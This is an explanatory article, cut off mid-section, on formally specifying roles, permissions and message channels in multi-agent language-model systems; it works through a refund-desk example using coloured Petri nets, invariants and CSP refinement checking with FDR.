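# Formal specification languages for roles, permissions and message channels in multi-agent AI systems

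## What does a specification of roles, permissions and channels say?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs that divide a task and exchange messages as they work. Each program, called an agent, receives messages, chooses actions and sends messages of its own. In current systems, a large language model usually chooses the actions. A formal specification describes such a system in a notation where every expression has one exact meaning. It lists which agent holds which role, what each role may do, and who may send what to whom. Engineers have long written such descriptions for network protocols and control software, because an exact description lets them work out whether a bad sequence of events is possible before the system runs.

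A language model by itself only turns text into text. It can act because the software around it offers it tools, which are functions such as a database query or a bank transfer. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives a goal as text, writes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. To call a tool, the model writes a short snippet, typically in the data format JSON, with the tool's name and parameters. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the output to what the model reads next. To add a tool, a developer often only has to describe it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The model chooses its actions using a policy learned in training, which nobody wrote out and whose responses nobody can list in advance.

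A role is a named position in the system, together with the actions, duties and message partners that belong to it, whoever fills it. The idea is older than language models. Asici, Gürcan and Kardas, in *Towards Engineering LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems*, trace it through several design methods for agent software, including Gaia, where a role combines responsibilities, permissions and protocols. A permission states that a role may perform an action on a resource under given conditions. It differs from an ability, which is what an agent can do in the current state. For example, an agent that holds the password to a bank account is able to pay from it, whether or not it has permission. A channel is a directed path along which one agent can send messages of stated types to another, so a channel from A to B does not let B write to A.

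### What MCP and A2A fix

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data. It specifies how a server lists its tools, with a typed schema for each tool's input, and how an application calls them. It does not specify who may call which tool, in what order or with whose consent. The MCP project writes in its overview that applications must obtain the user's consent before any tool call, but that the protocol cannot enforce this, so operators supply the checks. From February 2027, Google will require agents to reach Gmail, Drive and other Workspace programs through its own MCP servers or command-line tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. Those servers include permission checks and a human confirmation step for sensitive actions.

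The July 2026 version of MCP, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), made every request self-contained. The tool's name is now in a header, so a gateway can enforce permissions by reading the name and refusing the call. To carry information from one call to the next, the notes to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate recommend that the server issue an identifier and the model pass it back as an ordinary argument. An approval number would presumably be passed the same way, and a payment server that did not look it up would depend on the model having copied the right one.

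The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, links an agent to other agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists four objects whose form the protocol fixes: the card on which an agent advertises itself, the task, the message, and the artifact that a task produces. The protocol also fixes the states a task can pass through, but not what the skills on a card mean or what authority a caller has. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that an A2A request has no field for the skill or operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. Unless an extension adds such a field, there is none against which to check a rule such as "this caller may ask for a quote but not for a payment". A task can also pause for authorization, but the pause itself grants nothing,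 as Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide. A credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task, so the implementer, the issuer of the credential or an extension has to define what it covers.

Other agent protocols have the same gap. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 of them and found increasingly mature support for transport and message format, but little for checking that both sides mean the same thing. In their example, current protocols deliver an instruction to book a flight to Springfield intact, but have no built-in way to ask whether the sender meant Illinois or Massachusetts. Developers have to handle such clarification in prompts and in their own code around the protocol.

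### Why a prompt is not a specification

A framework for building multi-agent systems usually takes a configuration that lists the agents, a prompt describing each agent's role, the tools each can use, and the links along which one agent starts another. This is in effect a graph with text attached to the nodes. *Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Härer, 2025) gives a compact example in JSON. One entry defines a server-security agent. Its "invoke" field names a second agent, which writes audit reports, and lists the data to send to that agent (an address, a network range and a scan result). The field therefore defines an edge of the graph and something close to a message type for it. The entry for a network-security agent lists actions: save the model's answer to a file, extract the code from it, check the syntax, and run the code in a shell.

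A file like this specifies which agents start which others, but says little about what they may do. The shell action runs any code that passes the syntax check, so it permits roughly anything the operating system allows. The file also doesn't determine how the agents behave. Härer ran the same types of agent on four different models. The three large models, all state of the art at the time, completed all four server-security tasks. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters completed two and wrote a wrong shell command in each of the two it failed. Four tasks is a very small test, but it is enough to show that behavior also depends on the model.

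The role itself is written in the prompt. Asici and colleagues rank ten ways of specifying a role by precision, from plain language at the bottom, through diagrams and program code, to Petri nets in seventh place and formal languages such as TLA+ at the top. The ranking is rough, since a Petri net has a mathematical meaning as exact as that of a TLA+ formula. Asici and colleagues also find that roles for language-model agents rely solely on plain language.

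A specification divides all possible courses of events into permitted and forbidden ones, so two people who look at the same record of events must reach the same verdict. The prompt "You are the payment agent. Pay only approved refunds." probably makes good behaviour more likely, but it rules nothing out, because the model can still call the payment tool at any moment. It also leaves "approved" undefined. A customer's message that mentions a manager's approval may satisfy the model on one occasion and not on the next, and Sander and colleagues note that minor variations in a prompt can produce entirely different outputs. Asici and colleagues recommend that developers write the role in a more precise notation first and then translate it into a prompt. This is sensible, but the model still receives only a prompt, so the precision has to be used elsewhere, either in analysis before the system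 runs or as a standard against which software checks events while it runs.

### The refund desk

A shop's refund desk is small enough to specify completely, and it contains most of the difficulties. Intake, Checker and Payer are language-model agents. Intake reads customers' messages and turns each claim into a request with a number and an amount. Checker looks up the shop's refund policy. The Approver, a human, decides whether to grant the refund. Payer holds the payment tool, the function that moves money. An ordinary script could do Payer's job, and a careful designer might prefer one, but the example uses a language model because payment is the step where a wrong action costs money. Messages run along three channels: from Intake to Checker, from Checker to the Approver, and from the Approver to Payer.

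A request is always in one of six stages: received, with the checker, with the approver, approved, refused or paid. The table lists every move between stages, where *r* is the request number and *a* is the amount.

| Stage before | Event | Stage after |
|---|---|---|
| received | forward(*r*, *a*): Intake sends the request to Checker | with the checker |
| with the checker | report(*r*, *a*): Checker sends it to the Approver with the relevant policy | with the approver |
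| with the approver | approve(*r*, *a*): the Approver agrees and notifies Payer | approved |
| with the approver | refuse(*r*, *a*): the Approver declines | refused |
| approved | pay(*r*, *a*): Payer calls the payment tool | paid |

Each row is a labelled transition, a step from one state to another that carries the name of an event. A state determines which steps are possible next. The table uses the stage as the state of a single request; with two requests open, the desk has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of stages. An A2A task, for example, has nine states, four of them final, and a client that tries to cancel a task in a final state gets a named error, as Ghumare describes. Those states follow one task at one agent, but a payment at the refund desk depends on what somebody else did earlier.

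A trace is the sequence of visible events in one run of the system. If request 17 is for 40 euros and all goes well, the trace is receive(17, 40), forward(17, 40), report(17, 40), approve(17, 40), pay(17, 40).

### Safety, liveness and deadlock

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. If the trace above ended in pay(17, 400), that fifth event would break the requirement that payments match approvals, and no later event could undo the violation. More precisely, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. A program that watches events one by one can therefore recognise a violation when it occurs, but it can prevent the violation only if the event has to pass through it first.

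A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that request 17 eventually gets an answer. If the Approver has had the request for three weeks, the property has not been violated, since the Approver may still answer tomorrow. Formally, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can refute it. A shop would probably prefer a deadline, such as "an answer within five working days". This is a safety property, provided that the trace records the passing of time, because the trace then shows any violation by the end of the fifth day.

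Deadlock is a state in which the work is unfinished and no agent can take a further step. For example, a developer might add two precautions to the desk that each look harmless alone. Payer must wait for a confirmation from Checker before it pays, and Checker confirms only requests that already have a payment number, which Payer issues on payment. Together, these precautions leave every approved request permanently stuck. A request in the stage "paid" also has no next step, but it isn't deadlocked because its work is done. A system without deadlock can still fail to make progress. If Checker and Intake had channels in both directions and sent each other requests for clarification forever, a further step would always be possible, but the customer would never get an answer.

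### Five rules

The shop wants five things of its desk, and each of them is a condition on traces.

| Rule | Condition that every trace must meet | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no payment without a prior approval of the same request and amount | each pay(*r*, *a*) comes after an approve(*r*, *a*) with the same *r* and the same *a* | safety |
| R2: only Payer can pay | Payer is the agent behind every pay event | safety |
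| R3: Intake has no channel to Payer | no message goes directly from Intake to Payer | safety |
| R4: no request is paid twice | at most one pay event occurs for each *r* | safety |
| R5: every request is eventually refused or paid | each receive(*r*, *a*) has a later refuse or pay event for the same *r* | liveness |

A desk where nobody ever does anything satisfies R1 to R4. R5 excludes that case, and it is also the only rule that depends on the human, who must eventually decide.

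R2 concerns a permission and R3 a channel, and both are easy to read as guaranteeing more than they do. R2 uses the word "can", so it is a claim about ability. It is false if Checker also has the payment credentials, even if a policy document reserves payments to Payer. R3 bars only the direct path. A sentence that Intake copies from a customer's message may still reach Payer inside whatever Checker and the Approver pass along.

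R1 and R4 concern the order and number of events, and the table of stages covers part of what they require. If every event had to follow that table, R4 would hold automatically, since no row leads out of "paid". Most of R1 would hold too, because the only way into "paid" starts at "approved". But the stage "approved" does not record the amount the Approver agreed to, so the table would allow approve(17, 40) followed by pay(17, 400), a payment of 400 euros after an approval of 40. To state R1 in full, a notation needs states that carry data.

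All of this assumes that events follow the table, but nothing so far enforces that. If the three automated roles were filled by ordinary programs, an engineer could read their code and, at a desk this small, determine whether each rule holds. A learned policy has no such code to read. A specification can include the model's decision only as an opaque action, a step whose input and output types are known but whose result is not. How many of the five rules still hold when Intake, Checker and Payer are learned policies?

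## How does a coloured Petri net describe the agents and their channels?

A coloured Petri net can express all of R1, unlike the refund desk's table of stages, which records no amounts. In the net, messages are tokens that carry data, so the state of the desk includes the number and amount of every open request.

### Places, transitions and tokens

The plain Petri net, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in his 1962 doctoral thesis, is a graph with two kinds of node. Places, usually drawn as circles, hold tokens, and transitions, drawn as boxes, move them. Every arc connects a place to a transition or a transition to a place. The state of the net, called a marking, is the number of tokens on each place.

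Formally, a net is a tuple (*P*, *T*, *F*, *W*, *M*₀), in the notation of *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reason about such nets. *P* and *T* are finite sets of places and transitions, *F* is the set of arcs, *W* gives each arc a positive whole number as its weight (and counts as 0 where there is no arc), and *M*₀ is the initial marking. A transition *t* is enabled in a marking *M* if *M*(*p*) ≥ *W*(*p*, *t*) for every place *p*, which means that each place has enough tokens for *t* to take. Firing *t* produces the marking

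*M*′(*p*) = *M*(*p*) − *W*(*p*, *t*) + *W*(*t*, *p*).

Suppose the desk has a place Approved with two tokens, an empty place Paid, and a transition pay that moves one token from Approved to Paid. Then pay is enabled, and firing it leaves one token on each place. Because the tokens are indistinguishable, the net shows how many requests are approved but not which was for 40 euros and which for 400. A designer could give every combination of number and amount its own place, but the net would soon be too large to draw.

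### Colours, arc expressions and guards

Jensen (1994), in *An Introduction to the Theoretical Aspects of Coloured Petri Nets*, solves this by giving each token a value. For historical reasons, the values are called colours and their types are called colour sets, but a colour can be a number, a text, a list or any other value that a programming language can represent.

The formal definition has nine parts, (Σ, *P*, *T*, *A*, *N*, *C*, *G*, *E*, *I*). Σ is the set of types. *P*, *T* and *A* are the places, transitions and arcs, and *N* gives the two ends of each arc. The other four attach data to the graph. *C* gives each place a type, *G* gives each transition a guard (a true-or-false condition), *E* gives each arc an expression, and *I* gives each place its initial tokens. An arc expression such as (*r*, *a*) evaluates to the tokens that travel along the arc.

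Both can contain variables, so a transition fires only together with a binding, an assignment *b* of a value to each of its variables that makes the guard true. The pair (*t*, *b*) is enabled in *M* if every place *p* holds at least the tokens that the expression on the arc from *p* to *t* yields under *b*. In symbols, *E*(*p*, *t*)⟨*b*⟩ ≤ *M*(*p*), and after firing

*M*′(*p*) = *M*(*p*) − *E*(*p*, *t*)⟨*b*⟩ + *E*(*t*, *p*)⟨*b*⟩.

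This rule is the same as the one for plain nets, except that it uses multi-sets (collections in which the same value can occur more than once) instead of numbers.

Jensen's example is a database with a copy at each of several sites. When the manager at one site updates its copy, it sends a message to every other manager. Each message is a token (*s*, *r*) that names the sender and the receiver. Adding the guard [*s* ≠ d3] to the update transition prevents manager d3 from starting an update but still allows the others to, so the guard works as a permission. With five managers, the coloured net has 9 places and 4 transitions, while a typical plain net for the same system would have 97 places and 50 transitions. The gain is purely practical, since every coloured net translates into an equivalent plain net, though an infinite one if the types are infinite.

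### The refund desk as a net

At the refund desk, the basic token is a claim (*r*, *a*), where *r* is the request number and *a* is the amount in whole euros, from 1 to 1,000. The three channels become the places ToChecker, ToApprover and ToPayer. A token (17, 40) on ToPayer is a message about request 17, for 40 euros, that the Approver has sent and the Payer has not yet acted on. Four more places hold requests that are not in transit: Unused, Received, Refused and Paid. Unused starts with one token for each request number the desk can issue.

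The last place, Staff, records which agent fills which role. Its tokens are pairs (*x*, *k*) of an agent *x* and a role *k*. Every transition takes one of these tokens and puts it back unchanged, and the transition's guard determines which role the token must contain.

| Transition | Takes | Puts | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive | *r* from Unused | (*r*, *a*) on Received | *k* = intake |
| forward | (*r*, *a*) from Received | (*r*, *a*) on ToChecker | *k* = intake |
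| report | (*r*, *a*) from ToChecker | (*r*, *a*) on ToApprover | *k* = checker |
| approve | (*r*, *a*) from ToApprover | (*r*, *a*) on ToPayer | *k* = approver |
| refuse | (*r*, *a*) from ToApprover | (*r*, *a*) on Refused | *k* = approver |
| pay | (*r*, *a*) from ToPayer | (*r*, *a*) on Paid | *k* = payer |

A third field in the token could hold the policy text that Checker attaches to a report. The field is left out here because none of the five rules depends on that text.

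If the shop replaces the model behind Payer, the only change to the net is one token on Staff, as one would want of a role. R2 follows directly from the guard on pay. R3 is visible in the graph because Staff is the only place that receives tokens from one of Intake's transitions and passes them to pay, and its tokens come back unaltered, so they carry no message.

An action that a guard forbids cannot happen in the net, so the net represents a permission as if it were an ability. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) models ability separately by assigning to each transition the set of agents capable of firing it.

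The net represents values chosen by the learned policies as variables that no incoming token fixes. In receive, the amount *a* occurs only on the outgoing arc, so the transition can fire with any amount from 1 to 1,000. This transition represents an opaque action, in which Intake's model reads a customer's message and produces a number, and the net restricts only the number's type. Elsewhere the model chooses which enabled transition to fire and when. In forward, for instance, Intake cannot change the amount, because the same *a* is on both arcs. If a real Intake retyped the figure into its message, it could change the amount, so this arc describes the desk correctly only if software copies the number.

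### One request, step by step

Suppose Unused holds only the number 17, and a customer asks for 40 euros. Staff never changes, so the table leaves it out.

| Marking | Event that led to it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *M*₀ | (start) | 17 on Unused |
| *M*₁ | receive(17, 40) | (17, 40) on Received |
| *M*₂ | forward(17, 40) | (17, 40) on ToChecker |
| *M*₃ | report(17, 40) | (17, 40) on ToApprover |
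| *M*₄ | approve(17, 40) | (17, 40) on ToPayer |
| *M*₅ | pay(17, 40) | (17, 40) on Paid |

In *M*₃ both approve and refuse are enabled. They need the same token, so firing one disables the other. Jensen calls this a conflict. In *M*₄ only pay(17, 40) is enabled. Paying 400 euros would require a token (17, 400) on ToPayer, and there is none, so the payment that the table of stages allowed is impossible here.

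With two requests open, Checker could report on one while Payer pays the other. Jensen's rules allow both actions in a single step because they use different tokens. Two payments cannot occur in the same step because both would need the single Payer token on Staff.

### Proving R1 and R4

One run proves little, whereas a place invariant is an equation about the tokens that holds in every reachable marking. Proving an invariant only requires checking that it holds at the start and that no transition can break it, so the work grows with the number of transitions, not the number of runs.

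For R1, add a place Log, initially empty, and let approve put a copy of (*r*, *a*) on it. No transition takes anything off. The invariant is

*M*(Log) = *M*(ToPayer) + *M*(Paid).

All three places start empty. Firing approve adds the same claim once to Log and once to ToPayer, so both sides of the equation grow equally. Firing pay moves a claim from ToPayer to Paid, which leaves their sum unchanged, and the other four transitions are not connected to these places. The equation therefore holds in every reachable marking. When pay(*r*, *a*) fires, it puts (*r*, *a*) on Paid, so (*r*, *a*) must also be on Log. Only approve adds claims to Log, so approve(*r*, *a*) must have fired earlier with the same number and amount, as R1 requires.

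To check R4, we count the tokens with a given number *r* on every place except Log and Staff. The total starts at 1, from the token on Unused, and stays at 1 because each transition removes one such token and adds one back. Tokens never leave Paid, so a second payment of *r* would put two there, which is impossible when the total is 1.

An invariant also helps find mistakes. Suppose a developer adds a transition called retry, which puts (*r*, *a*) back on ToPayer when a payment times out but leaves the record on Paid. Both equations fail at exactly this transition. The failure points to a real mistake, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through, and the customer may then get the money twice.

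A reachability graph, which Jensen calls an occurrence graph, can give the same results. It has a node for each reachable marking and an arc for each event that leads from one marking to another. A program builds it by starting from *M*₀, firing every enabled event, and repeating this for each new marking until no new ones appear. With one request number and one possible amount, the desk has 7 markings and 6 arcs. To check R1, the program confirms that every arc labelled pay(*r*, *a*) starts from a marking with (*r*, *a*) on Log. For R4, it confirms that no marking has two tokens with the same number on Paid.

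The graph covers only the instance for which it was built, whereas the invariants hold for any number of requests. With all 1,000 amounts, one request gives 6,001 markings and two give about 36 million. But a graph reveals problems that nobody thought to look for. If the shop limited Payer's permission by tightening the guard on pay to [*k* = payer and *a* ≤ 500], both invariants would still hold, but an approved claim for 600 euros would stay on ToPayer forever. The graph would show this deadlock as a marking with unfinished work and no outgoing arc.

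R5 does not follow from any invariant. Without that limit, every open request has a path to Refused or Paid, but an enabled transition need not fire, so a run in which the Approver does nothing is a valid run of the net. R5 requires the extra assumption that an event that stays enabled eventually happens, which is similar to what Jensen calls justice. This is an assumption about a person and three learned policies, and nothing in the net supports it. R5 also differs from liveness in Jensen's sense, where a transition is live if it can become enabled again from every reachable marking. At a desk with finitely many request numbers, no transition is live in that sense, even if every customer gets an answer.

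Neither proof depends on how an agent decides, so both hold whether a script or a language model chooses the next event. Both require every actual payment to be a firing of the *pay* transition. Neither shows that the approved amount was what the customer was owed, since *receive* accepts any amount.

### Agents as nets of their own

The net above shows an agent only as a name on Staff. One of several ways to model what the agent does internally is a hierarchical coloured net, in which a single transition on an upper level stands for a whole net on a lower one, much as a line in a program can call a subroutine. The report transition could stand for a net in which Checker searches the refund policy, calls the model and assembles the message. Jensen describes hierarchy as a way to build large nets from smaller ones with defined interfaces, so the developer of Checker could work on the inner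 net while the outer one stayed fixed.

Another method starts with one net per agent and joins them. Adobbati and Mikulski (2023), in *Analysing Multi-Agent Systems using 1-safe Petri Nets*, merge the transitions that two agents share, so that neither can take the step until both are ready. They prove that the joined net behaves exactly as the combined system of agents does. A shared transition requires both agents to act at once, whereas a channel place can hold a message until the receiver is ready, which is closer to how agents built on language models usually communicate. Joining nets can also permanently disable an action that was possible in each agent's own net, as with the two precautions that locked up the refund desk. Adobbati and Mikulski give a procedure that can in some cases detect such an action from a fragment of the joined net, but the worst case is no easier.

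In Rüdiger Valk's nets within nets, the agent is itself a net and moves through a larger net as a token. In *Robustness*, Köhler-Bussmeier and Capra distinguish three kinds of event in the two-level version. The outer net can move the agent without changing its inner marking, as when the shop transfers Payer from one server to another. The agent can fire an inner transition without moving, as when Payer looks up an account number. Finally, an inner and an outer transition can fire together, as they would for pay, because it changes both the desk and Payer's record of its own actions.

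Köhler-Bussmeier and Capra use this structure to study agent crashes. A crash empties the agent's inner net, so nothing inside it can fire. They prove that any sequence of events still possible after a crash was already possible before it. Crashes therefore cannot cause a double payment at the desk, and R1 to R4 still hold after any number of crashes, but R5 can fail after one. The proof covers only agents that stop, so it does not apply to a language model that misreads a message and keeps working. Köhler-Bussmeier and Capra also concede that their "let it crash" assumption does not hold in general.

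### Nets for agent conversations

Researchers first applied coloured nets to conversations between software agents around 2000, when agents followed hand-written rules. Nowostawski, Purvis and Cranefield (2001), in *A Layered Approach for Modelling Agent Conversations*, built on 1999 proposals by Cost and others. In their nets, tokens represent messages, each role has its own subnet, and an arc from one subnet to another represents a message between agents. They separate the protocol, which fixes the possible exchanges, from the policy by which an agent chooses among them. In one of their examples, the protocol lets a buyer ask for a price and then accept or reject it. One possible policy is to ask several sellers at once and take the lowest offer. Nowostawski and colleagues wrote simple policies into guards and arc expressions, and counted this as an advantage of Petri nets over the other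 notations they compared. When the agents are language models, the protocol can still be a net, but nobody can write down the policy.

*Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems* (De Silva, Winikoff and Liu, 2003), which summarises a 2002 thesis, describes an agent that wants to buy a laptop at an auction it has never used. The auctioneer sends it the bidding protocol as a Petri net, extended with labels for the messages to send and receive and for the functions to run. Before using the net, the buyer checks it for errors in form, harmful loops and threats to its privacy. A step that reads the buyer's credit card number is acceptable only if the buyer already wants the item and the protocol includes a later delivery.

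The buyer marks as unsafe any step that fails a check or would inevitably lead to an unsafe step. It marks as unusable any step that it can no longer reach. If this rules out the starting place or every final place, the buyer rejects the protocol. Some conditions concern the future, such as whether the auctioneer will deliver, and analysing the net cannot ensure that they will be met. For these, the buyer asks for a guarantee immediately before paying, but it still depends on the auctioneer to keep its word. De Silva and colleagues call their work mostly theoretical and left the complete system for later. Their question has become more practical since then, because an agent today can easily receive instructions from a server it has no reason to trust.

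Lahlouhi (2014), in *Validation of the Development Methodologies*, objects that coloured nets are not sufficient for describing agents. They represent processing, control flow and data, but have no notation for an agent's control over its own behaviour or for speech acts, which are actions performed by saying something, such as asking, promising or approving. Lahlouhi exempts hybrid notations, which use a coloured net for some aspects and other symbols for the rest. The extended nets of de Silva and colleagues are an example, since each label for sending a message has a slot for the type of speech act, such as "inform" or "bid".

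The objection is right that a net gives such a label no meaning. At the refund desk, approve is an approval only because it enables the later payment. This is enough for R1, but a rule about what the Approver is committed to after approving, such as an obligation to explain the decision, would need its own places and transitions. The lack of a notation for an agent's control matters less when a language model makes the decisions, because there is no explicit decision procedure to write down.

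### Nets around language models

Recent designs use the net to coordinate agents and leave the language model to interpret text. *Beyond Prompt Chaining* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) presents TB-CSPN, in which agents have one of three roles. A consultant, usually a language model, reads a text and produces a token with weighted topics. A supervisor, either a human or a set of rules, turns the token into a directive, and a worker carries it out. For a news item about a new AI chip, the token might contain "AI_sector: 0.9", and a rule that acts on any topic above 0.85 would fire. The rule's guard checks only the weight the model assigned, not whether that weight is right.

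Borghoff and colleagues report that TB-CSPN was 62.5% faster and made 66.7% fewer model calls than a pipeline built with LangGraph, a popular framework for chaining model calls. Both systems processed the same 30 financial news items. TB-CSPN called a model once per item, to extract the topics, and used rules for the rest. The LangGraph pipeline called a model three times per item, once for each role. The 66.7% reduction therefore follows from the designers' decision, made in advance, to use one call instead of three. TB-CSPN processed 199.5 items per minute and the LangGraph pipeline processed 74.8, so TB-CSPN took 62.5% less time per item, about what one would expect after removing two of three slow calls.

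Neither figure measures whether the directives were correct or whether a forbidden event could occur. They also don't isolate the effect of the Petri net. A LangGraph node can run ordinary code, so a developer could replace two model calls with the same threshold rule and probably get most of the saving. In the scaling test, total memory stayed near 21 megabytes as the number of agents rose from 10 to 100, so memory per agent fell from 2.12 to 0.21 megabytes. Borghoff and colleagues take this as evidence against the usual worry that Petri nets have too many states to analyse. But that worry is about the number of reachable markings, which the test doesn't measure because a running program stores only the current marking.

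AGENTIC-NETS, which Leu proposed in 2026, sorts transitions by the kind of operation they perform, whereas TB-CSPN sorts agents by role. The six types are PASS, MAP, HTTP, LLM, AGENT and COMMAND. They cover deterministic automation, single model calls, autonomous loops of bounded length, and isolated actions on the outside world. Because each transition shows its type, a tool can divide any workflow into a deterministic part and a bounded non-deterministic part before the workflow runs. The division stays the same if the operator switches to another model. Leu's evidence is a preliminary analytical evaluation and a case study of a pipeline that extracts and validates knowledge.

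At the refund desk, this typing would split the pay transition in two. Payer's decision to pay would be an LLM or AGENT transition, the transfer itself would be an HTTP or COMMAND transition, and the place between them would be an obvious spot for a check. The types alone would not enforce R2, because they specify the kind of operation but not who performs it, so a designer would also need the guards on roles.

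*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a coloured Petri net in which each transition is also labelled with the action it performs, the principal responsible for it, and whether the supervising software can prevent it. The software, not the model, holds the current marking. It treats every tool call the model proposes as untrusted, tries to match it to a transition, and checks whether that transition is enabled. At the refund desk, such software could prevent the pay transition but not the arrival of a customer's message, and it could not make the Approver decide.

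## How does a process algebra describe them?

A process algebra describes each agent at the refund desk as a separate process, whereas a coloured Petri net describes the whole desk as a single graph. It combines the processes with a few operators that obey exact laws. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (Groote and de Vink, 2026) traces the idea to two 1973 papers in which Robin Milner proposed basing the meaning of programs on their actions. Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) grew out of those papers. Tony Hoare presented Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) as a programming language in 1978, and by 1985 it had become a process algebra much in Milner's style. CSP is enough for a desk with a fixed staff. Milner's later pi-calculus also covers systems whose channels change while they run.

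### Each agent as a process

An event in CSP is an instantaneous action, such as pay(17, 40). The process STOP performs no events. The arrow → puts an event in front of a process, so approve(17, 40) → pay(17, 40) → STOP performs an approval, then a payment, then nothing. To repeat its work, a process starts itself again after its last event.

A choice can be external or internal. *A Fair Kernel-Lock-Free Claim/Release Protocol for Shared Object Access* (Chalmers and Pedersen, 2025) defines the external choice *P* □ *Q* as a process that behaves as *P* or as *Q* depending on the events its environment offers. The internal choice *P* ⊓ *Q* also behaves as one of the two, but the environment has no influence on which. Payer makes an external choice when it accepts an approved claim, because the Approver determines which claim arrives. The Approver's decision to grant or refuse is internal.

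CSP also uses internal choice to represent opaque actions, such as those of a learned policy. When Intake's model reads a customer's message and produces an amount, nothing outside the model determines that amount, so the process contains an internal choice over all amounts from 1 to 1,000.

| Agent | Process | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | INTAKE(*r*) = ⊓ₐ receive(*r*, *a*) → forward(*r*, *a*) → INTAKE(*r* + 1) | receive, forward |
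| Checker | CHECKER = forward?(*r*, *a*) → report(*r*, *a*) → CHECKER | forward, report |
| Approver | APPROVER = report?(*r*, *a*) → (approve(*r*, *a*) → APPROVER ⊓ refuse(*r*, *a*) → APPROVER) | report, approve, refuse |
| Payer | PAYER = approve?(*r*, *a*) → pay(*r*, *a*) → PAYER | approve, pay |

The symbol ⊓ₐ stands for an internal choice over all amounts *a*. A question mark means the process accepts whatever values the other side sends. Intake numbers the requests in order, so no two share a number, and R4 depends on this.

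The alphabet of a process is the set of events it can take part in. The whole desk is the parallel composition

DESK = INTAKE(1) ∥ CHECKER ∥ APPROVER ∥ PAYER,

in which an event happens only if every process with that event in its alphabet performs it at the same moment. The event forward(1, 40) is therefore Intake's sending and Checker's receiving in one, much like the shared transitions that Adobbati and Mikulski merge when they join nets. No message is ever in transit. To model a channel that holds a message until the receiver is ready, a designer adds a process for the channel itself, such as BUFFER = sent?(*r*, *a*) → delivered(*r*, *a*) → BUFFER.

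We can use the laws of the algebra to find a deadlock by calculation. Under one law, *P* ∥ *Q* = STOP if *P* can begin only with event *x*, *Q* can begin only with a different event *y*, and both events are in both alphabets. This law applies to the two precautions that deadlocked the desk earlier. Payer can begin only with Checker's confirmation, confirm(17), and Checker can begin only with Payer's payment number, number(17), so Payer ∥ Checker = STOP.

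### Permissions in the alphabets

R2 and R3 follow from the alphabets alone. R2 holds because only Payer's alphabet contains pay. R3 holds because Intake's and Payer's alphabets share no events, so no message can go directly from one agent to the other. A designer can check both rules by reading the last column of the table, without knowing the order of events.

This is convenient, but an alphabet is easy to misread. If a designer adds pay to Checker's alphabet, Checker gains a veto over every payment, not the power to pay, because a shared event needs all its participants. To describe a desk where Checker also holds the payment credentials and could pay alone, the designer needs separate events for the two agents, such as payer.pay(17, 40) and checker.pay(17, 40). R2 then forbids every checker.pay event.

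In CSP, a process by definition cannot perform an event outside its alphabet. For a running agent, the surrounding software has to enforce this restriction. An agent that can open a shell probably has a much larger alphabet than its designer wrote down.

### R1 as a process

In CSP the requirement is a process too, one that allows everything the rule allows. For a single claim *c* = (*r*, *a*), R1 is

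R1(*c*) = (approve(*c*) → RUN) □ (other → R1(*c*)),

where "other" stands for any event except approve(*c*) and pay(*c*), and RUN accepts every event forever. Until the approval occurs, everything is possible except the payment. Afterwards everything is possible.

A process *Q* trace-refines a process *P*, written *P* ⊑ₜ *Q*, if every trace of *Q* is also a trace of *P*. The desk obeys R1 if it trace-refines R1(*c*) for every claim *c*. It does, because PAYER performs pay(*c*) only directly after approve(*c*).

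FDR checks such refinements automatically for finite processes. Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, a page of the FDR manual, explains the search. FDR turns both processes into graphs of states and labelled steps, then explores pairs of states, one from the specification and one from the implementation. In the trace check, it checks whether the specification state in each pair allows every visible event that the implementation can perform next. If not, FDR stops and reports the steps that led to that pair. It explores pairs in order of their distance from the starting pair, so the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible.

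The desk passes only because PAYER copies the approved amount. If the model behind Payer types the amount itself, the honest description is

CARELESS = approve?(*r*, *a*) → ⊓ₓ pay(*r*, *x*) → CARELESS,

with an internal choice over every amount *x*. When FDR checks the desk with CARELESS against R1(1, 400), it can report the trace

receive(1, 40), forward(1, 40), report(1, 40), approve(1, 40), pay(1, 400).

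The first four events leave the specification in its starting state, because none of them is the approval of 400 euros. That state forbids pay(1, 400), but the desk can perform it. The counterexample proves that the description allows the wrong payment, but doesn't show how often a real model would make it. There are 999 equally short counterexamples, one for each other amount the Approver might have approved, and FDR can report a different one from run to run when it uses several processor cores. A viewer then shows which component processes performed each event, as Cocotec's *Debug Viewer* illustrates, so the developer can find the agent responsible.

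A search of this kind can find errors that tests would probably miss. *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language* (Pedersen and Chalmers, 2025) recounts the example of a program for an imaginary Mars rover. The program could deadlock, but testing would have needed over 90 days to reach a 50% chance of triggering the deadlock once. FDR found it immediately and produced a trace showing how it arose.

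### What a process may refuse

Trace refinement only rules out bad events. STOP trace-refines every process, so a desk that does nothing passes every trace check, just as it satisfies R1 to R4.

The stable failures model also records what a process can refuse. A state is stable if the process can take no internal step and must wait for its environment. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), which means that after the trace *s* the process can reach a stable state where it refuses every event in the set *X*. One process refines another in this model if the second has every trace and every failure of the first.

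Suppose the shop forbids Payer to pay more than 500 euros:

LIMITED = approve?(*r*, *a*) → (if *a* ≤ 500 then pay(*r*, *a*) → LIMITED else STOP).

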